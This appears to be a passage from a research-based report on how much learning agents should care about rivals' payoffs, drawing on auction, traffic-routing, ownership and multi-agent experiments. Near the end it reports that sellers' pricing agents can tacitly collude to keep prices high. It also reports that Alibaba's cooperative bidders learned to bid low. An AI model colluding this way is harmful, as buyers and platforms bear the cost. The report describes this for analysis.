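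López and Vives found that some overlap becomes more attractive as spillovers increase. In their simulations, the w that maximizes total surplus also rises with the number of firms, with how strongly buyers respond to price, and with how much research lowers costs. When firms are few, they already have a lot of power over the price, and each firm's research benefits fewer others. In one set of simulations, overlap was never worthwhile with fewer than five firms.

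The case for a balance is weaker when only consumers count. Total surplus includes each firm's profit, which López and Vives proved always rises with w, but consumers gain only if output rises and the price falls. In the intermediate range, research lowers production costs, but firms keep the savings and charge buyers more.

In one of López and Vives's examples with straight-line demand, the best w for total surplus becomes positive at a spillover of about 0.4. The best w for consumers stays at 0 until the spillover reaches 0.91, then jumps to 1. It jumps because, in this version of the model, whether raising w increases or decreases output doesn't depend on the current level of w, so consumers do best with either no overlap or as much as possible. López and Vives cite estimates that put the average spillover across US industries at 0.4 to 0.5. If those estimates applied to this example,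 some overlap would raise total surplus slightly, but consumers would be better off without it.

The timing of research can change this ranking. If firms commit to research before they compete, the best w is sometimes 1 for consumers but lower for total surplus, because firms spend so much on research that the cost offsets part of the benefit to buyers.

The best w also depends on how closely the firms compete. Vives considers firms that sell different products and set prices. If the products are unrelated, the firms have no competition to weaken, so full concern is best for both consumers and total surplus whenever there are spillovers. In a simulation with eight firms and a spillover of 0.9, the best w falls as the products become closer substitutes, then rises again as they become nearly identical. Competition over nearly identical products is so intense that some concern for rivals barely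 raises prices, while the benefit to research remains large.

Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, tested the theory on listed US companies. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and sales in each industry to measure how closely the firms competed. IBM and Intel, for instance, have similar technology but sell in largely different markets, while IBM and Apple are close on both measures. Shared ownership should therefore help innovation more between IBM and Intel than between IBM and Apple.

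As predicted, the link between shared ownership and innovation was more positive when firms had similar technology and more negative when they sold similar products. More shared ownership went with more innovation at about half of the firms and with less at the other half. These results are mostly correlations, so Antón and colleagues looked for a causal effect using BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed the ownership of many firms at once. They found limited evidence that shared ownership increased patenting among technologically similar firms, but none that it increased research spending. They also found no robust evidence that it harmed innovation among product rivals.

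### The dispute over shared ownership

Many economists doubt that shared ownership changes how firms behave. The best-known evidence that it does comes from airlines. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported that US fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines had more owners in common. Their measure combined ownership data with each airline's share of the route.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that market shares explain the link between common ownership and higher fares. When they recalculated the measure of common ownership with made-up ownership data and real market shares, it was still associated with higher fares. When they used real ownership data and made-up market shares, the link disappeared. They also object to how the original study treated bankruptcy. At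 least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and the link becomes much weaker if shareholders are assumed to lose control of a bankrupt airline.

The original researchers replied in Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects…"*. They found that the test meant to hold market shares fixed used a measure strongly correlated with those shares. They report that changes in ownership did predict changes in fares in a test that properly separated ownership from market shares.

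Later studies have mostly avoided the disputed measure. Ederer and Tecu's review describes two that model airline competition directly and find higher prices, although one finds a much smaller effect than full concern for shareholders' other investments would imply. A study of breakfast cereals found that prices fit self-interested firms better than firms that fully served their shareholders' wider interests, but it couldn't rule out that firms gave those interests a smaller weight. Tecu co-wrote the original airline study, so the review isn't neutral, but it reports studies on both sides. Together, these studies make a positive but modest w more plausible than the high values that ownership records imply.

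Another objection is that nobody has shown how shareholders get managers to compete less hard with rivals. A fund that owns a few per cent of a company doesn't set its prices. Ederer and Tecu respond that the fund may not have to do anything. If large shareholders approve pay that depends little on the company's performance, managers have less reason to compete hard. In a study that Ederer co-wrote, the link between chief executives' wealth and company performance was 10.5% weaker at firms at the 75th percentile of shared ownership than at firms at the 25th.

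This reply creates a problem for the argument about research. López and Vives's argument for overlap relies on firms working harder to cut costs, but managers with weak incentives may also put less effort into cutting them. Learning agents avoid this particular problem because a designer can add concern for rivals to the reward without weakening the reward for the agent's own performance.

The López and Vives model also assumes a fixed number of firms, but shared ownership may discourage new ones from entering. Ederer and Tecu cite a study of medicines that had lost legal protection, which found that generic manufacturers were less likely to enter the market when they shared more owners with the brand-name company. In another study they cite, airlines' behaviour was best explained by assuming that they considered their shareholders' stakes in rivals when deciding which routes to enter, but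 only their own profits when setting fares. This behaviour also mixes cooperation and competition, but the cooperation consists of staying out of each other's markets.

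## Whether a mix beats both extremes when the agents learn

The formulas for the best concern weight assume that agents have reached an equilibrium. Learning agents may settle somewhere else or never settle, so the case for a mix also needs experiments. In the apple-picking worlds described earlier, partial reward sharing did at least as well as a team reward, but those worlds had no prices or customers.

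The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has tried mixed rewards in its advertising auctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 system in which each bidding agent's reward was the value won by its own advertisers plus the total value won by everyone. If both parts have equal weight, an agent's own value counts twice and everyone else's counts once, which makes w = 0.5. The reward included the total because a single agent bids well alone, but thousands of independent agents push up one another's costs.

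Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, ran a fuller test at the same company, with competitive, cooperative and mixed agents. The study used data from 2020 and 2021, and bidding methods have improved since, but it remains useful because later market studies seldom vary the reward mix so directly.

### Bidding on a budget

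In the study's basic model, agents bid for one advertising slot at a time. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each agent tries to win as much value, such as clicks or purchases, as it can before its budget runs out. Its payments use up the budget but aren't subtracted from its reward, so it gains nothing from money left over at the end.

Wen and colleagues used two baselines. In the competitive baseline, each agent's reward was the value it won itself. In the cooperative baseline, all agents received a team reward, the total value won by everyone. Agents in both baselines used the same method, each learning separately to predict the reward from each possible bid.

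In a small simulation with two agents, both extremes had problems. When the agents competed and agent 1 had 70% of the combined budget, it won about twice as much value as agent 2, although slots were worth the same to both on average. Agent 1 could afford to outbid agent 2 even for slots that agent 2 valued more. With the largest budgets, a team reward raised the total value won from about 57 to 64, because slots went more often to the agent that valued them most. But the platform's revenue fell by more than half, from 69–85 to 26–30, because the cooperative agents had learned to bid low and save their budgets.

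The bidders' restraint does less harm than the two sellers' restraint, which leaves some buyers without goods. When bidders hold back, the slot still shows an ad. Low bids move money from the platform to the advertisers, but they don't destroy value as long as the advertiser who values the slot most still wins.

### Splitting the reward by bid

To get a mix, Wen and colleagues added up the value won by all the agents and divided it according to their bids. If agent i bids bᵢ, its share of the total is

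exp(bᵢ/τ) / (exp(b₁/τ) + … + exp(bₙ/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the bids affect each agent's share of the reward. Suppose two agents bid 3 and 2. At τ = 0.1, the higher bidder gets more than 99.99% of the reward, which is almost pure competition. At τ = 1 it gets 73%, and at τ = 4 it gets 56%. As τ grows, the split approaches equal shares, which is a team reward.

Under this split, a losing agent can increase its share by bidding closer to the winner, whereas with a fixed concern weight, its reward from a slot doesn't depend on how much it bid. Because the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding closer also raises the price, which protects some of the platform's revenue.

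Wen and colleagues also worked out when an agent would let another win. Suppose a slot is worth v₁ to agent 1 and a smaller amount v₂ to agent 2. If agent 2 matches agent 1's bid and agent 1 wins the tie, each gets half of v₁. Agent 2 is most tempted to outbid agent 1 when agent 1 makes the lowest allowed bid and agent 2 can make the highest. If these bids are D apart, agent 2 still prefers to let agent 1 win when

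v₁/2 ≥ v₂ / (1 + exp(−D/τ)).

This always holds if the slot is worth at least twice as much to agent 1. Otherwise it requires

τ ≥ D / ln(1/(2v₂/v₁ − 1)).

The paper's theorem inverts this last fraction, but its proof leads to the version here. If bids run from 0 to 5 and the slot is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.8 to agent 2, τ must be at least 5/0.511, or about 9.8.

The main experiments kept these bid limits but set τ to 4. At that temperature, agent 2 is certain to give way only if it values the slot at less than about 64% of agent 1's value. If agent 1 values the slot at 1 and agent 2 values it at 0.8, agent 2 gives way only if agent 1 bids about 3 or more. A moderate temperature therefore prevents the most wasteful wins but still allows some competition when the agents' values are close.

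The theorem covers a single auction without budgets. There, the split gives agent 1 a reason to bid as high as possible and agent 2 a reason to bid just below that. Over a whole day, limited budgets lower the bids.

### Bars against low bids

To keep bids from falling too far, Wen and colleagues added a minimum bid, or bar, during training. An agent that bid below its bar received no reward. A second learning agent set each bar and earned the price paid in the auction only if the bid cleared the bar, so it tried to raise the bar without exceeding the bid. The researchers removed the bars after training, so the auction rules stayed the same.

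They tested the bars on agents with the mixed reward and fairly large budgets. The table shows averages, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Bars during training | Welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 (3.3) | 99.6 (18.2) |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 (1.4) | 114.3 (17.1) |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 (0.4) | 164.9 (1.3) |
| Learned | 103.9 (1.2) | 134.6 (8.2) |

Learned bars raised revenue by about 35% with almost no change in welfare. A fixed bar of 4 raised revenue by about two-thirds but lowered welfare.

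### What the mix achieved offline

The main offline tests used six hours of real search auctions from November 2020, with nearly 400 ads competing for each slot. Training a separate agent for every advertiser was impractical, so Wen and colleagues sorted advertisers into three groups by whether they wanted clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts. One agent per group chose an average bid, and each advertiser adjusted that bid according to how much it valued the slot.

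An agent's own reward was the value won by its whole group, so even in the "competitive" baseline, advertisers cooperated within three large groups. The experiment compares three rival groups with one big group. It doesn't test the case where every advertiser's agent is purely self-interested.

The researchers measured each group's result as a percentage of the most it could have won, and added the three percentages to get welfare. They ran each method three times.

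| Reward | Welfare, equal budgets | Revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 104.1 (0.8) | 86.8 (1.2) | 99.6 (0.6) | 85.0 (2.9) |
| Cooperative | 104.3 (2.3) | 66.9 (10.2) | 103.0 (2.4) | 52.9 (12.4) |
| Mixed, with learned bars | 105.3 (1.3) | 80.6 (3.2) | 103.4 (0.7) | 69.0 (3.6) |

With equal budgets, the mix had the highest welfare, but only by about one point. The spreads overlap, and three runs are too few to show that the mix beat either extreme. With unequal budgets, the mix clearly beat competition on welfare but did no better than a team reward.

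All these differences are small compared with the benefit of learning to bid at all. When advertisers used the bids they had set by hand, welfare was 64.5 and revenue 16.9.

When budgets were unequal, the mix raised welfare but left the click group worse off. That group, which had three times the budget of the poorest group, saw its result fall from 35.3 under competition to 31.3 under the mix, while the purchase group rose from 29.2 to 33.5 and the cart group from 35.1 to 38.6. Calling this an improvement assumes that 1% of the possible clicks is worth the same as 1% of the possible purchases.

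Revenue differed much more. With equal budgets, the mix brought in 20% more than a team reward, and with unequal budgets it brought in 30% more, although the team-reward results varied a lot between runs. In both cases it brought in less than competition. The mix therefore mainly kept most of the welfare from cooperation while giving up less of the platform's revenue.

The bars could explain part of this result, because the cooperative baseline didn't have them. Wen and colleagues tested the mix without bars by varying the temperature τ, again with unequal budgets. Welfare was 99.6 under competition, 101.2 at τ = 2, 103.1 at τ = 4 and 101.9 with a team reward. Revenue was 79.3 under competition, 74.8 at τ = 2 and 57.5 with a team reward. So at τ = 2, the agents achieved about 70% of the welfare gain from a team reward and kept 94% of the revenue earned under competition.

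### Why revenue has to count separately

Welfare includes what the winners pay, as in the auction guarantees described earlier, so revenue is a transfer from the winners to the platform. If total value is the only goal, the platform's lost revenue is not a reason to reject a team reward.

The mix is the best choice only if the platform's revenue counts as a goal in addition to welfare. Suppose each point of revenue counts as much as k points of welfare. At τ = 2, the mix is best if k is between about 0.04 and 0.36. A team reward is best below that range, and competition is best above it. The exact limits mean little because the scales are arbitrary and the welfare differences are small, but the ranking clearly depends on how much weight revenue gets.

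A platform might need the income to pay for the service that attracts users, or it might just want a larger share, as the two sellers do when they raise their price. Even if revenue deserves extra weight, a mix may not be the best way to protect it. A team reward with bars, which Wen and colleagues didn't test, might have combined high welfare with higher revenue.

A five-day live test in early 2021 compared mixed agents, trained with bars, against competitive agents on 1% of the display advertising traffic at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. With the mixed agents, welfare was 4.6% higher and platform revenue was 3.9% lower. All three groups of advertisers gained between 4% and 5%, and they paid about 8% less for each unit of value.

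The live test is more realistic than the simulation, but it had no cooperative agents, so it can't show that a mix beats both extremes. The paper also reports no margin of error for the live test. The result is encouraging for advertisers, but a 3.9% loss of revenue is large for a platform. For comparison, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *PlatformBid* that the video company Kuaishou fully adopted a new bidding method after a 13-day trial in which the method raised platform revenue by 0.30%.

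### Later auction studies

Yang and colleagues built a test market in which 48 advertisers bid against one another, and used it to compare nine bidding methods. They found that advertisers could drift together towards low bids, particularly when sales were rare. To counter this, they set a floor price at 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original data. The floor protects revenue without changing the agents' rewards, but a slot now goes unsold if no bid reaches the floor.

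Yang and colleagues also measured how far each advertiser's cost per sale was from its target, and how much this gap varied among advertisers. Methods with less variation tended to score higher, which the researchers interpret as a benefit of cooperative behavior. This is weak evidence. The score penalizes advertisers for exceeding their cost targets, so the two measures are not independent. When sales were rare, one of the two methods with the least variation scored only about half as much as the best method. And because the researchers didn't vary how much agents cared about one another, their comparison is better evidence about bidding methods than about cooperation.

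Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared independent bidding with full coordination in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*. Each agent tries to win as much value as possible while meeting a return-on-spend target. Under coordination, only the coalition member with the highest value for a slot bids on it, and the others bid zero.

In six simulations with artificial data, Guan and colleagues found that coordination raised the value won by the coalition by 0.4% to 5%. They also report this value minus payments, which implies that payments fell by 22% to 77%. As at Alibaba, cooperation changed who kept the money much more than it changed the value won.

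In a test based on prices from a real advertising log, a coalition of four won 50% more value and paid 17% more. Much of the gain probably came from slots that outside bidders would otherwise have won. Guan and colleagues proved that if the coalition's two highest values are competitive enough with outside bids, its members eventually bid arbitrarily high. They can afford this because they save money whenever the only serious rival for a slot is another member. But an outsider may then lose a slot that it values more. The study doesn't measure the outsiders' losses or the platform's revenue, so it doesn't show that coordination helps the market as a whole.

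### Energy trading

Researchers have also trained agents to trade electricity among neighbours, who may have solar panels or batteries. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each agent served only its own local grid. In simulations, the agents' learned bidding increased renewable energy use and the community's economic welfare.

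*LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow for Real-Time P2P Energy Trading* (2025) instead gives every agent the same reward. Payments between neighbours cancel out, but each household's use of the network affects everyone's voltage, and the shared reward is meant to make agents keep the voltage within its limits. The two studies used different simulations, so we can't tell from their results which reward is better.

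*Coordination of Electrical and Heating Resources by Self-Interested Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing a mix. Its agents could earn money by selling power on the market or by helping the local system meet its goal. Giving the two equal weight made the whole system perform worse, because some agents, especially those running combined heat and power plants, withheld flexible capacity when market prices were high. Adding market income worked better than standard penalties alone, but not as well as high penalties without the market. Combining high penalties with market income helped little more.

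These market tests used only one day of prices, so the result may not apply to other days. It still shows that giving private income and the common goal equal weight has no special advantage. When the market price is high enough, an agent with equal weights will follow the price.

### Changing only the reward

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, varied the reward mix on a much larger scale. They built 20 simulated environments with two to six agents, including models of Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD screens and of Apple's App Store. In each, an agent repeatedly chooses how much of its resources to put into cooperation. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms with seven random seeds each, and used three kinds of reward:

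- private, where each agent receives its own payoff (w = 0)
- integrated, where it also receives a weighted share of the others' payoffs, plus terms for trust or reciprocity in some environments
- cooperative, where everyone receives the average payoff (w = 1)

Partners can put different weights on each other's payoffs. In the model of the LCD venture, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, while Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64, because Sony depended more on Samsung than Samsung did on Sony.

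Pant and Yu calculated how much higher an algorithm's return was with integrated rewards than with private ones, as a fraction of the integrated return. The median was 24% in environments about trust, about 30% in those about interdependence or reciprocity, and 60% in those about collective action. These figures may not reflect a benefit from mixing, because each return appears to be measured in the reward the agent was trained on. An integrated reward also counts other agents' payoffs, so it can be higher even if nobody is better off.

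The two sellers show how misleading this can be. Each earns 900 with private rewards and about 992 with w = 0.5. But with w = 0.5, each seller's reward also includes half of the other's profit, which brings it to about 1488. Pant and Yu's measure would put the mix's contribution at about 40%, although profits rose by only 10% and buyers paid more. The measure would still have been 33% if the sellers had ignored the new reward and kept making 30 units each. A fully cooperative pair would earn more profit than the mixed pair, 1012.5 each, but would have a lower return.

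The return was lower with integrated rewards in only 5 of 287 combinations of algorithm and environment, all of them about trust, but these cases are more informative than the others. Integrated rewards include extra terms, so unless those terms were negative, the agents must have learned to behave in ways that earned them less.

### How the learning method affects the comparison

Changing the reward also changed which algorithms did best. Separate methods train each agent on its own, while centralised methods let each agent use information about all the agents during training. In the App Store model, the best separate method earned 8.1% more than the best centralised one when rewards were private, but 1.7% less when they were integrated and 3.5% less when they were cooperative. Switching from private to integrated rewards changed which type did better in 11 of the 20 environments.

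This matters for the Alibaba study because Wen and colleagues trained all their agents separately. A centralised method might have made the team reward look better. Researchers who compare rewards using only one learning method can mistake the method's strengths for effects of cooperation.

Three related algorithms failed completely under some rewards in Pant and Yu's model of the volunteers who develop the Apache web server. They ran each algorithm with 13 seeds per reward type. All 39 runs with integrated rewards and all 39 with cooperative rewards broke down because the training calculations stopped producing valid numbers. Only 4 of 39 broke down with private rewards. These failures alone do not show that cooperation destabilised the agents.

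A follow-up test makes that unlikely. Pant and Yu ran the same three algorithms for a shorter time, with all three rewards and three learning speeds. All 135 runs broke down at the same training step, including those with private rewards. They attribute the success of private rewards in the longer runs to a later first update, which gave those agents time to collect enough experience. Other algorithms learned in the same environment with every reward. The breakdown therefore came from a numerical weakness in the three algorithms, but a researcher who tested only those three could have mistaken it for the effect of a conflict of interest.

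Private rewards also failed in a negotiation environment, where one algorithm ended up with negative returns in three of seven runs. The same algorithm earned positive returns with integrated rewards. A change from negative to positive is harder to explain by how the rewards are added up, so this is better evidence that concern for a partner can help agents learn, though it comes from only one algorithm in one environment.

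None of the 20 environments models price-setting or bidding, and Pant and Yu acknowledge that such markets would need a different framework. But they added a form of competition to the LCD venture by letting each agent choose how much of the joint gain to grab, from 0 to 1. With the weights on each other's payoffs unchanged and the penalty for grabbing at its lowest, agents using one algorithm grabbed about 0.06 when they could capture little of the gain, and about 0.42 when Pant and Yu doubled the rate of capture. Under the same rules, agents using another algorithm mostly learned not to grab.

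## What happens when only some of the agents cooperate

In most of the experiments so far, every agent in a group had the same kind of reward. In a real market, each maker chooses its own agent's reward and can't force a rival to build a cooperative agent. A market with many makers is therefore more likely to contain a mix of cooperative and selfish agents than agents that are all mildly cooperative. These two kinds of market can have very different outcomes even when their average concern weight is the same.

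If both boats in the fishery have w = 0.5, they fish 51.4 hours in total and earn about 992 each. If instead one has w = 1 and the other w = 0, the cooperative boat drops an hour for every hour the selfish boat adds, to keep the total at 45. The selfish boat keeps adding hours until it fishes all 45 and the cooperative boat stays in port. The fleet earns 2025, the most it can, but the selfish boat gets all of it. In the sellers' version, buyers pay the full cartel price of 55 even though only one of the two agents cooperates.

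With nine boats, a few cooperative ones achieve much less. They all stay in port and earn nothing, while the selfish boats fish more.

| Fully cooperative boats | Fleet's total hours | Each selfish boat earns | Fleet earns | Fleet earns if all nine share the same average concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 81 | 729 | 729 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 800 | 1161 |
| 4 | 75 | 225 | 1125 | 1807 |
| 7 | 60 | 900 | 1800 | 2001 |
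| 8 | 45 | 2025 | 2025 | 2020 |

A lone altruist doesn't always lose this much. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) studies two large users of a network who slow each other down by diverting traffic onto each other's links. If one commits to caring about the other's delays, its own delays can fall, in some cases enormously. This works only if the other user believes the commitment and changes its routes in response.

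### When more altruists help

On Pigou's two roads, described earlier, selfish drivers can't take over the space that altruists leave, because each driver makes only one trip. Suppose half the drivers are altruists. The selfish half use road B, where the trip then takes half an hour. One more car on B would spend half an hour there and delay the other drivers by a combined half hour, which adds up to the same hour it would spend on road A. So the altruists take road A, and the average trip is 45 minutes, the best possible. If every driver were instead mildly cooperative, with w = 0.5, two-thirds would take road B and the average would be about 47 minutes, slightly worse than with the mixed population.

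Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, proved a more general result for games where each player picks one resource from the same list, such as a road or a server, and delays rise linearly with the number of users. If a fraction a of the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

(4 − 2a)/(3 − a).

This ratio falls steadily from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half are altruists and 1 when all are. If every player instead has a concern weight of a, an earlier result the paper cites gives 4/(3 + a), which is about 1.14 at a = 0.5. Both formulas describe worst cases, so they don't conflict with the Pigou example.

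The proof divides the resources into those that at least one altruist uses and those that only selfish players use. An altruist leaves a resource if moving would lower the total delay, so the resources with altruists are never more crowded than in some assignment that minimizes total delay. All the excess delay therefore comes from the resources that only selfish players use, and these account for a smaller share of the total delay as altruists become more common.

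This guarantee covers only equilibria in which players make fixed choices. Suppose ten players each pick one of ten identical servers at random, and a server's delay equals its number of users. The total delay averages 19, compared with 10 if each player used a different server. No player, however altruistic, can improve on this alone, because all the servers are equally crowded on average. Agents that are still learning can end up in such a pattern, so the favourable bound doesn't apply to them as the 4/3 bound for selfish drivers does.

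Chen and colleagues also found games in which altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse. Suppose two firms equally split the cost of a facility that costs 4, when a facility that costs 1 could serve them both. If one firm moves to the cheaper facility, it saves 1 but the other pays 2 more. A selfish firm would move, but a firm with w = 0.5 is indifferent, so both may stay. The best equilibrium is still for both to use the cheaper facility.

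### When altruists make things worse

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, measured the harm that altruists can do with the perversity index:

perversity index = total delay at the worst equilibrium with altruists / total delay if everyone were selfish.

An index above 1 means altruism can do harm. Brown's worst case has only three roads. In the version below, x is the fraction of all drivers on road 2, and half the drivers (group A) are not allowed to use road 3.

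| Road | Travel time | Open to | Traffic if everyone is selfish | Traffic if group A is altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | Everyone | Nobody | Group A |
| 2 | 2x hours | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
| 3 | 1 hour | Group B only | Group B | Nobody |

If everyone is selfish, all trips take an hour, which is the lowest possible average. Suppose group A becomes altruistic. A group A driver on road 2 spends an hour there and adds a total of one hour to the other drivers' trips, so road 1 seems no worse to that driver. If all of group A moves to road 1, group B can fill road 2, where a trip still takes an hour. Group B gains nothing, group A's trips take twice as long, and the average rises to 1.5 hours.

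The altruists wrongly assume that the other drivers will stay where they are. Leaving road 2 would help if nobody took their place. A planner who foresaw group B's response would keep group A on road 2.

If road 1 takes exactly 2 hours, altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, so there are several equilibria. The original arrangement is one of them, and the worst has an average of 1.5 hours. But the harm doesn't depend on this tie. If road 1 takes 1.9 hours, the only equilibrium has all of group A on road 1, and the average is 1.45 hours.

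Brown proved that nothing worse can happen with linear delays on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delays are polynomials of degree p at most and a fraction r of drivers are selfish, the perversity index is

1 + p × (the smaller of r and 1 − r).

When most drivers are selfish, the reasoning is fairly simple. On these networks, selfish drivers as a group never lose from others' altruism. An altruist counts the delay it causes others as well as its own. The total is at most p + 1 times its own delay, so it may accept a trip up to p + 1 times as long as before. The average delay is therefore at most r + (1 − r)(p + 1) = 1 + p(1 − r) times what it was before.

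The harm is greatest when the population is evenly split. For linear delays, the index is then 1.5, which is higher than the price of anarchy of 4/3 for selfish drivers. The gap grows as delays become steeper. Yi and Wei (2026) note in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* that traffic planners often use a formula in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. With that formula, the index reaches 3, while the price of anarchy for selfish drivers is about 2.15.

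### Why the two results differ

The main difference is whether both types have the same options. Chen and colleagues let every player use every resource, while Brown's altruists can't use road 3. If they could, they would take it, and the average would stay at one hour. Agents in a market may also have unequal options, for example when one company's agents can buy only from approved suppliers.

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied the same kind of network as Brown. They showed that turning more selfish drivers into altruists never increases total travel time if both types may use every route and drivers may combine the roads in every way that leads to the destination. Both conditions matter. In one of their counterexamples, the two types have the same routes, but no driver may turn from one particular road onto another.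 Total travel time is 4 when everyone is selfish and 5 when half the drivers are altruists.

Altruists can do harm outside traffic too. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, studied large populations whose members cooperate or defect. They proved that altruists can do harm only if the total payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate, so that the total at intermediate shares falls below a straight line drawn between the two extremes. In their example, a pair earns 21 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, but if only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. When about 47% of the population cooperates, the average payoff is about 16, which is 20% lower than if everybody defected. An altruist has no reason to switch strategies at that point, because a small change in the share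 either way barely affects the total.

This worst outcome is unstable, however, so agents that learn by trial and error are unlikely to stay there. If slightly more than 47% cooperate, each further cooperator raises the total, so altruists move towards full cooperation. If slightly fewer cooperate, altruists move towards defection, which is no worse than the selfish outcome.

### How much harm is typical

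The perversity index describes the worst possible network, so it is a poor forecast for a given one. Yi and Wei worked out conditions under which altruists help, do harm or make no difference on a particular network with equal access. Altruists never do harm when the network is a chain of junctions joined by parallel roads. They make no difference when every route takes the same time on empty roads, because altruistic and selfish drivers then rank the routes in the same way.

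Yi and Wei also calculated how total travel time on a six-road network changes as the share of altruists grows from zero to one. With their delay formulas, it falls by about 6% overall, though not steadily. When they replaced one road with a slower one that is less prone to congestion, total travel time rose until about 5% of drivers were altruists, but by less than 0.1%.

The harm in this example is therefore far smaller than Brown's 50%, although Yi and Wei chose their networks to illustrate the theory. Estimating the typical effect would take a large sample of real networks or markets. Yi and Wei also proved that, if delays are convex, a single company controlling all the altruistic cars would produce the same equilibria, as long as it takes the selfish drivers' routes as given. So the harm doesn't come from a lack of coordination among the altruists.

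### Experiments with mixed groups

Experiments can show whether learning agents run into these problems, although the ones below use roads, apples and shared resources instead of prices. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the drivers in a simulated city with learning vehicles. They gave the vehicles one of six kinds of reward, including selfish, altruistic and malicious ones, and found that the effect on everyone else varied greatly with the reward.

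*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) compares two kinds of altruistic vehicle at a simulated traffic bottleneck. Vehicles with a milder, "relaxed" altruism reduced the total cost, but the reduction levelled off as these vehicles became common, and ended up clearly smaller than the reduction from "dedicated" altruists.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tested variety more directly in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, using two games much like the apple-picking worlds described earlier. They gave each agent a target angle for dividing rewards between itself and the others. At 0° everything goes to the agent, at 45° rewards are equal, and at 90° everything goes to the others. An agent received its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target. Each population had 30 agents, who played in random groups of five. The table shows some of the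 average group rewards, with equality in brackets (1 is fully equal).

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Spread around 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Spread around 75° | 1168 (0.76) | 1939 (0.87) |
| All 90° | 1553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

Populations of only altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents received most of it. Each agent favoured rewards for the others, so most did the unselfish work while a few specialised in collecting apples. The median agent earned more in varied populations than in uniform ones, 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup.

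This is weaker evidence for variety than it seems. The uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, so none matched the best varied populations, which averaged around 75°. The success in Cleanup could come from that average instead of the spread. The two kinds of population had the same average only at 45°, where the difference in HarvestPatch was well within the variation between runs and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The agents within each varied population also had fairly similar angles, so these populations are closer to a mildly cooperative population than to Brown's split between full altruists and selfish agents.

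In the varied Cleanup population that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher angles, the more cooperative ones, cleaned more of the river. They therefore did more of the work that earns no reward, though the imbalance was far less extreme than with the boats that stay in port.

Selfish agents can also learn to treat partners differently. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained a selfish learner against partners with varied preferences. In games like Chicken, where the best move depends on the partner, it learned to adapt to each partner and coped better with unfamiliar ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, it learned a single policy for everyone and did poorly with new partners.

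Results for language-model agents depend heavily on the model and the setting. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of agents lived off a shared stock that could collapse. When the agents followed fixed rules, groups made up entirely of altruists did best if the stock grew slowly, and groups with half altruists usually did best if it grew quickly. Smaller language models often survived longer when their instructions made them selfish, because altruistic ones sometimes took too little and starved.

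*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varies the share of selfish agents in a group across three games. As that share grew, welfare collapsed in every model's groups, though faster in some than in others. Gemini's strategies held up best in a public goods game, and Claude's in a game where the group must contribute enough to avert a collective loss. When agents drew on a common resource, Gemini's strategies worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones, so results from tests with a few agents may not hold in a market with many.

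## Whether cooperation among sellers' agents becomes collusion against buyers

Sellers' agents can keep prices high together even if each is designed to maximize only its own profit, because an agent may avoid undercutting the others if it predicts that doing so would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Buyers' agents can do something similar. Alibaba's cooperative bidders, for example, learned to bid low.

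Buyers lose as much from tacit collusion as from an explicit cartel charging the same prices, but the law is less suited to preventing it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) notes that for over a century, US law has dealt with price-fixing by banning secret deals between sellers. Programs that each adjust their own price may raise prices without any such deal.

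### How punishment keeps prices high

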